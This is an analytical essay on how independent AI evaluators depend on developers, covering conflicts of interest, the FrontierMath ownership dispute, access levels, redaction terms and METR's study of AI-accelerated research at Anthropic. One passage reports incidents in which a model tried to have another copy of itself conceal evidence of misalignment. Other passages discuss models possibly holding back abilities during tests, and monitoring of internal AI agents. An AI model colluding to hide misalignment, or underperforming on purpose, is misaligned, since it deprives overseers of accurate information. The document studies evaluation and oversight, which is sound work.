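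AEF-1's general requirement to disclose potential conflicts could cover both cases, but it lets the evaluator decide what counts as a conflict. A specific question would require an answer. Disclosure also does not remove a conflicted evaluator from the team, and readers who learn that an evaluator was negotiating for a job still don't know whether this affected the result.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shareholdings by competitors of the company they are assessing but, as Bak-Coleman points out, does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire must disclose it but can keep assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, a competitor's stake could bias an evaluator against the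 company it is assessing, so a rule that covers only ties to that company is incomplete.

Two American heart associations limit what people with conflicts of interest can do when writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a developer's former employee explain the developer's software but leave the conclusions to others.

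AEF-1 has gaps, but it has made some ties and poor working conditions visible. For example, we know SecureBio was short of time because SecureBio filled in the checklist. Developers have no similar obligation to explain why they chose an evaluator, what they paid or which other evaluators they turned down.

### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

A developer that owns a test can train a model on the questions or tune its harness to them. Even if it does neither, it can study the questions to find where its models need to improve. It may also control when others learn that it owns the test.

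Evaluators' dependence on developers became a public dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Leading models solved about 2% of its problems at the time. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored over 25%, and Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. It admitted it should have been more transparent with its contributors.

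In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%. There are several innocent explanations for the gap:

- The public o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December.
- OpenAI may have used more computation or a stronger harness. Its December chart also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI later measured.
- OpenAI used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

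The change of problems alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all of those problems, o3 would have scored at least 16% with the same answers, even if it had failed every added problem. The model version and the amount of computation could easily account for the rest. Errors in the problems, which Epoch AI corrected in 2026, make the exact size of the gap less certain.

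None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The late disclosure still mattered because people who read the score in December were likely to assume that OpenAI did not own the test. Outsiders also could not repeat the result, since OpenAI had not released the model.

Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems. If OpenAI's access had given a model a large advantage, the model should do worse on those 50. If it solved a quarter of the other 250 problems but only five of the 50, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If it solved nine of the 50 instead, chance could easily explain the difference. A holdout set of this size can therefore reveal a large unfair advantage but may miss a modest one. OpenAI could also see the 50 questions, so it could still prepare for the kind of mathematics they required.

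An evaluator that owns the test can try to keep even the questions secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in which Google cannot see the prompts the evaluator uses. Google DeepMind staff expect this to matter most for cybersecurity evaluations and evaluations by governments. This setup prevents a developer from collecting the questions during a test, but it cannot show whether they had already leaked.

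### Evidence from pollution audits and drug studies

The examples from AI show how evaluators depend on developers, but not how much that dependence changes their findings. The best causal evidence on this comes from a trial of pollution auditors, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning about half to a new system. In this system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for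 accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

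Because the researchers assigned the plants at random, differences between the plants cannot easily explain the result. But the new system changed several things at once, so the trial does not show that a central pool of money would have worked without random assignment, repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy.

Research on drugs and medical devices provides broader but weaker evidence. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined findings from 75 papers that had compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies:

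| Outcome | Rate in manufacturers' studies relative to other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the other studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the manufacturers' studies did. However, manufacturers choose which trials to fund and may prefer those they expect to succeed, so some of the difference could reflect better drugs rather than biased research.

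The manufacturers' studies did no worse than the others on most standard checks of study quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). The bias may therefore lie in choices these checks do not cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. An AI developer could similarly compare its new model in a strong harness with a competitor's model in a weak one. The comparison could be misleading even if an evaluator ran both tests flawlessly.

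The Gujarat trial is relevant to AI testing because the auditors were measuring something physical and still adjusted their reports to suit their clients. Evaluators of AI systems often have more room for judgement, because they have to decide how long to keep trying to get better performance from a model and whether a success counts as cheating. Developers and the public also care whether a result falls above or below a threshold.

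The size of the effect among pollution auditors in Gujarat does not apply to AI evaluators. Those auditors depended on fees from the plants, while METR depends on developers mainly for access. A developer may also want a high score from one evaluator and a low score from another, so there is no single direction of error to correct for. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, but repeating an AI test may require access to a model that has since changed.

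A similar trial of AI evaluators would be difficult because there are so few evaluations to randomise. A more practical step would be for a second team to repeat a random sample of the tests on the same model version, without the first team knowing in advance which tests would be repeated. This would show whether evaluators with closer ties to a developer make more errors in its favour.

### Separating payment from choice

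Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. A law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund. An oversight body would decide which organisations are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would pay them and assign them to models. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not pick the replacement.

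Their paper draws on arrangements in other fields, which divide these roles in different ways:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does or assigns the checking |
|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through legally required fees | The Food and Drug Administration reviews the companies' trial results |
| "Skilled person" reviews in British finance | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints a reviewer |
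| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The board, whose members have contracts with the trust |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Committees that work independently of the sponsors |

In drug approval, the fees fund the agency's review, but companies still sponsor many of the underlying trials. Lundh and colleagues found more favourable results in company-sponsored studies. If AI companies similarly paid for an official to read evaluations they had commissioned themselves, much of the bias could remain.

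A trust is easier to set up because it does not need a law. Meta's trust for its Oversight Board initially received $130 million over six years, and Meta cannot simply take the money back. But Meta decides whether to add more, so the board still depends on the company in the long run. AI developers could set up a similar trust for evaluators, though any company unhappy with the results could stop contributing.

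Licensing evaluators would address competence and could set rules on conflicts of interest. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which lets organisations apply to the state for recognition as independent verification organisations. The law does not require AI developers to use them, and developers that do could still choose the most lenient one, as banks did with the officially designated rating agencies. A bill in Congress would require large developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months.

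Having a third body assign evaluators would take away the developer's power to reward a lenient one, but it could be slow. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators submit plans and that a committee assess their expertise, security, conflicts of interest and price. If this took two months, the model would probably no longer be the leading one, since leads last about seven weeks. The third body could avoid the delay by assigning evaluators to a developer for a year at a time. Longer assignments would also let evaluators learn how to get the best performance out of the developer's models, but would give them more time to form the personal ties that rotation is supposed to prevent.

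Kalkar and colleagues want to pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more failures. This would remove the financial reward for pleasing the developer, but an evaluator would earn the same for a competent routine test as for an exhaustive search for hidden abilities. They would therefore review the quality of evaluators' past work when giving out new assignments and set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Repeat tests resemble the checks in Gujarat and would make each evaluation more expensive.

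The shortage of qualified people may be harder to fix than the shortage of money. Anthropic already expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture, and it could pay a similar sum into a pool if one existed. But most of the bodies in the proposal would have to be created or given new powers, and they would need experts to license evaluators, assign them and check their work. Most of these experts would have to come from the same small group as the evaluators and the developers' safety teams.

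## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer can still reach a wrong conclusion because the developer showed it too little, or reach a correct one that it can't publish. The agreement between them usually settles what the evaluator may see and what it may publish before testing starts.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give or withhold: use of the model, information about it, and time.

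With black-box access, the most limited kind, the evaluator sends the model a task and reads the answer, sometimes along with the chain of thought. The developer may also supply a helpful-only version, but the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations or its log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. With white-box access, the evaluator sees all of the internals and can train the model further.

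Log-probabilities help evaluators find rare answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). An evaluator with access to log-probabilities could see the 0.1% chance in a single query. This works less well for long answers, because a model can phrase a correct one in many ways.

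Further training helps evaluators test a model that may be refusing or holding back. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test, and the evaluator then trains it on a few dozen similar tasks with solutions. If the score jumps to 60%, the model probably had most of that ability already, since so little training is unlikely to have taught it so much. If the score stays at 20%, the evaluator has better reason to believe the model can't do the tasks it failed.

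Information about the model matters too. If the developer shares its own test results, an outsider who gets a much lower score on a similar test knows that something may be wrong with their setup. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Use of the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
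| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator who sees a model complete an attack can conclude that the model is able to do it, but can conclude much less from a failure. At AL2, the evaluator can investigate why the model failed and look for blind spots in the developer's own tests. AL3 gives the best grounds for concluding that a model lacks an ability, because the evaluator can try to bring it out by training the model and examining its internals. Even then, someone with a better method might bring out the ability later.

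The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term. It mentions best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues interpret as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3. A developer could still argue that AL1 is appropriate for a major release.

Evaluations do not always fit a single access level. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol only through OpenAI's servers, which is black-box access, but OpenAI also gave METR more than minimal information. It supplied the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company.

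Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A helpful-only model could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of which files each person opens.

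Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and withholds the strictest level from most of its own staff. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but the attacks show why a developer might hesitate to share secrets with an outside organisation.

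### Why an independent test can underestimate a model

Independent evaluators can still get a wrong score if their harness is faulty. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a test, but an outside team's harness stops it too early in a quarter of its runs. If those runs fail and the others succeed 60% of the time, the score is 45% (0.75 × 0.60). A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more could release this one without them, even though the team had no reason to favour the developer.

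More runs would not help. After 100 runs with a score of 45%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 35% to 55%, so the model could still be over the threshold. After 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 42% to 48%, and the team would be confident of the wrong conclusion. A second independent team using the same harness would probably agree with the first.

Finding the error means reading the transcripts, which takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chain of thought would also help, because it can show whether a model refused a task, misunderstood it or tried and failed.

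Evaluators who wait until a model is public have more time, but they may be unable to collect enough runs because of limits on how often customers can use the model.

Rushed evaluators can also overestimate a system's ability, because without time to check successful runs, they may count cheating or a checker's mistakes as real ability. They can discover this error by examining the successes they recorded, but they have no record to examine for an ability that never appeared.

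To combine its expertise with the outsiders' independence, the developer could supply its best harness and its own scores, and the outsiders could try to beat those scores. If they can't reproduce the developer's scores, both sides can look for the cause before anyone publishes. Both sides could still overlook a better harness, so the outsiders would still need time to try their own ideas.

### How METR's publication terms have changed

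METR's early work gave the public very little protection. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. METR did them under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected the results to affect whether a model was released.

By 2025, METR was publishing reports with some material removed. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the material removed from its GPT-5 report included details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

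An assurance checklist asks a developer to confirm facts that outsiders cannot check. METR used one in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, because it expected its assessment to depend on certain assumptions. METR saw unredacted internal material but could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers could learn which assumptions mattered but not exactly how Anthropic had answered.

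For the first Frontier Risk Report, in early 2026, METR prepared a private report for each participating company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could use in the public version. A company could therefore learn about its own weaknesses in more detail than the public could.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally block conclusions based on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential information, not conclusions about safety, and OpenAI kept to it. But because OpenAI had the legal power to block conclusions, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

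Under terms like these, a developer that shares more information also gains the right to block more of the report. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. Someone testing only the public product would not have known about these incidents, but could have published everything they found without asking OpenAI.

METR lists its evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers, and it accepted no payment for either. Readers cannot tell from this label who could change the text or stop its publication. METR's footnote on Sol is more useful because it distinguishes what OpenAI did from what it had the right to do.

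METR had different terms for its study at Anthropic that autumn. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could state its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was removed.

### METR's autumn study at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. It published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic and METR had begun planning the project earlier in the year, and it was separate from the embedded assessments that Anthropic promised in September.

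uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, lists the evidence METR received. It included measurements from different stages of training, the amount of computing power Anthropic used for each, and benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research, along with forecasts for future models. METR interviewed the staff responsible.

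The internal models included three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence.

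The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure, 1.9, was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval, so it is weak evidence that progress sped up further between the two estimates.

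METR also considered why its figure could be wrong. Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. If the normal rate had been 25% higher than the one METR used, the increase would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than elsewhere. The figure could also be too low, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects and some growth rates had increased recently.

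#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to Anthropic's use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

Most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers. METR heard that fully autonomous AI work was not yet the main cause, though there were signs it would soon matter more. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR had already objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

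Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR estimated. In informal Slack polls, people using the most capable internal model said that on average they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was about twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Faster work by individuals also does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the human work 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes about 54% as long (1/2 + 1/24), which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

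METR had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in February for similar reasons. It found problems with the number of people surveyed, the wording and the answer choices, and cited its own research showing that people estimate productivity gains badly. In the autumn, METR could compare the survey answers with training data and benchmark scores, so its estimate depended less on what staff believed about their own productivity.

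The study found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR looked at algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments. But its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Research usually becomes harder as the easiest improvements run out, and progress depends heavily on computing power. A doubling therefore needs an unusually large increase in something else. The staff's surprise makes it less likely that they found what they were looking for, though they may still have shared an error in how they interpreted the data.

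### Anthropic's August report and METR's findings

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, two days after METR's study began. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI assistance had made its internal AI research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI assistance had doubled its speed. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes this judgement as less certain than before, because the company's best task-based tests had become saturated.

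METR's estimate of a doubling does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement, because the two rest on different comparisons. Anthropic compared its work with what it would have achieved at the time without AI, while METR compared the company's current progress with its progress in an earlier period.

METR's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much AI speeds up progress. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, the increase is 1. AI accounts for about 80% of that, or 0.8, so without AI the new rate would be 1.2. Progress is therefore about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 / 1.2). This assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old rate and that the effects of the different causes add up. With the same 80% share, METR's lower and upper estimates of 1.3 and 3 for the new rate give about 1.2 and 2.1.

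Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its work could therefore have been true in August, and perhaps in October. But METR also read the private version of the August report and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Readers can't tell how large the understatement was, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

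The wording matters for Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it. Someone could object that automation explains most of the doubling but not all of it. If AI caused 80% of the increase, automation alone would have raised the old rate by 80%, slightly short of doubling it. But the uncertainty in both METR figures is much larger than this shortfall.

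Crossing the threshold would also meet one of the policy's two conditions for requiring an outside review of a future Risk Report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR nevertheless reviewed two sections. It published its review of the section on misalignment on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, nearly twelve weeks after the report itself.

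A review of a company's report is limited by what the report leaves out, which can be most of the evidence even when nothing is redacted. When METR reviewed the February report, there were no specific redactions for it to comment on, but Anthropic had relied on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that it only summarised. *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence through other work but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

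### Who benefits from redaction

Anthropic said it redacted METR's autumn study to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He believed Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

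This argument is reasonable for some kinds of evidence. A description of a training method that makes models learn twice as efficiently could help a competitor copy it. The argument is weaker for a graph that shows only how quickly performance has improved, though competitors could still learn from it which approaches are worth pursuing. Outsiders cannot judge how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

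Anthropic also had a commercial interest in keeping its methods secret, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Both reasons can be genuine, but they usually lead to the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more.

uncutnews.ch gives METR's account of the cost. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. If the evidence had been clear, readers might reasonably have accepted a short summary from someone they trusted. With ambiguous evidence, they would have benefited more from seeing it and reaching their own conclusions. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

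METR tried to reduce this problem with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said this table and other notes covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether progress could keep accelerating.

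Redaction can mislead readers even if nobody uses it to hide unfavourable evidence. Suppose six pieces of evidence suggest that progress will keep accelerating and four suggest that it won't. Five of the six describe secret training methods, so the developer redacts them. Readers now see one piece of evidence for acceleration and four against it. An evaluator that can publish only the remaining evidence would give them the wrong impression. It can at least warn them if it is also allowed to state its conclusion and disclose that important evidence is missing.

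A second evaluator could examine the complete report under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. This would check METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's methods. Anthropic could also release some of the evidence later, once competitors had developed similar methods or Anthropic had stopped using its own. Evidence released after a year would come too late to help with decisions about current models, but researchers could use it to check whether METR had interpreted it well.

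McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against its policy. If Anthropic uses different methods, the comparison could be informative, but it would not be an independent check, because Anthropic would control both its own report and what METR could reveal.

### Embedded assessments

METR's autumn study relied on internal information that evaluators could not have obtained by testing a finished model. Embedded assessments would make access to such information more regular.

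American law already provides for inspectors at nuclear plants, in banks and in meat production. AI developers currently invite their evaluators, which lets them decide how much those evaluators see. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer in advance:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
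|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | At least all three |
| Where do they get information? | Computer systems, staff, documents | Access like that of employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
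| Which terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that an assessment took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, a government body | A senior employee first, then the board or oversight body |

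They add that evaluators should eventually take particularly serious problems to a government body if other oversight fails. Evaluators should also get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them.

Decisions about supervision, advance notice and where evaluators work affect one another. A developer may want to supervise evaluators who can see its secrets, but supervision also shows the developer what they are looking for. The developer could then fix one problem before the evaluators have measured how common such problems are. An unannounced check would give the developer less time to prepare, though staff might need to help the evaluators use unfamiliar systems. Working in the developer's office reduces the need to send secret files elsewhere but makes evaluators more likely to come across secrets unrelated to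 their assessment.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would control the rest of the text and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. In its autumn study, METR could state whether redactions affected its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A narrower right would have stopped Anthropic from removing harmless internal facts. But it might not have changed much, because Anthropic could argue that information useful to competitors was sensitive under almost any definition.

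Detailed reports every three months would be more frequent than many developers' current schedules. An evaluator who works inside the company continuously can warn staff as soon as a problem appears, but the public may not hear about it until the next report, so the rules for urgent warnings matter even when reports are regular.

#### The pledges of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the company's September 2026 pledge without waiting for its competitors. He described embedded assessments as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they announce. OpenAI made a similar pledge. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support, which is much weaker than a commitment to admit evaluators by a certain date.

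Charnock, Williams and colleagues found the two short assessments earlier that year, at Anthropic and OpenAI, valuable but limited in time, staff and scope. In October, METR published the results of another three-week project at OpenAI. The project, carried out with Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring. Such projects can show whether safeguards work, but they do not measure a model's capabilities or how fast those are improving.

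The agreements that followed the pledges let evaluators stay longer. To judge what the embedded teams eventually publish, readers will need to know what information the teams requested but did not get, as well as what the developer later redacted, because a refusal early in an assessment can prevent a finding from being made, leaving nothing to redact.
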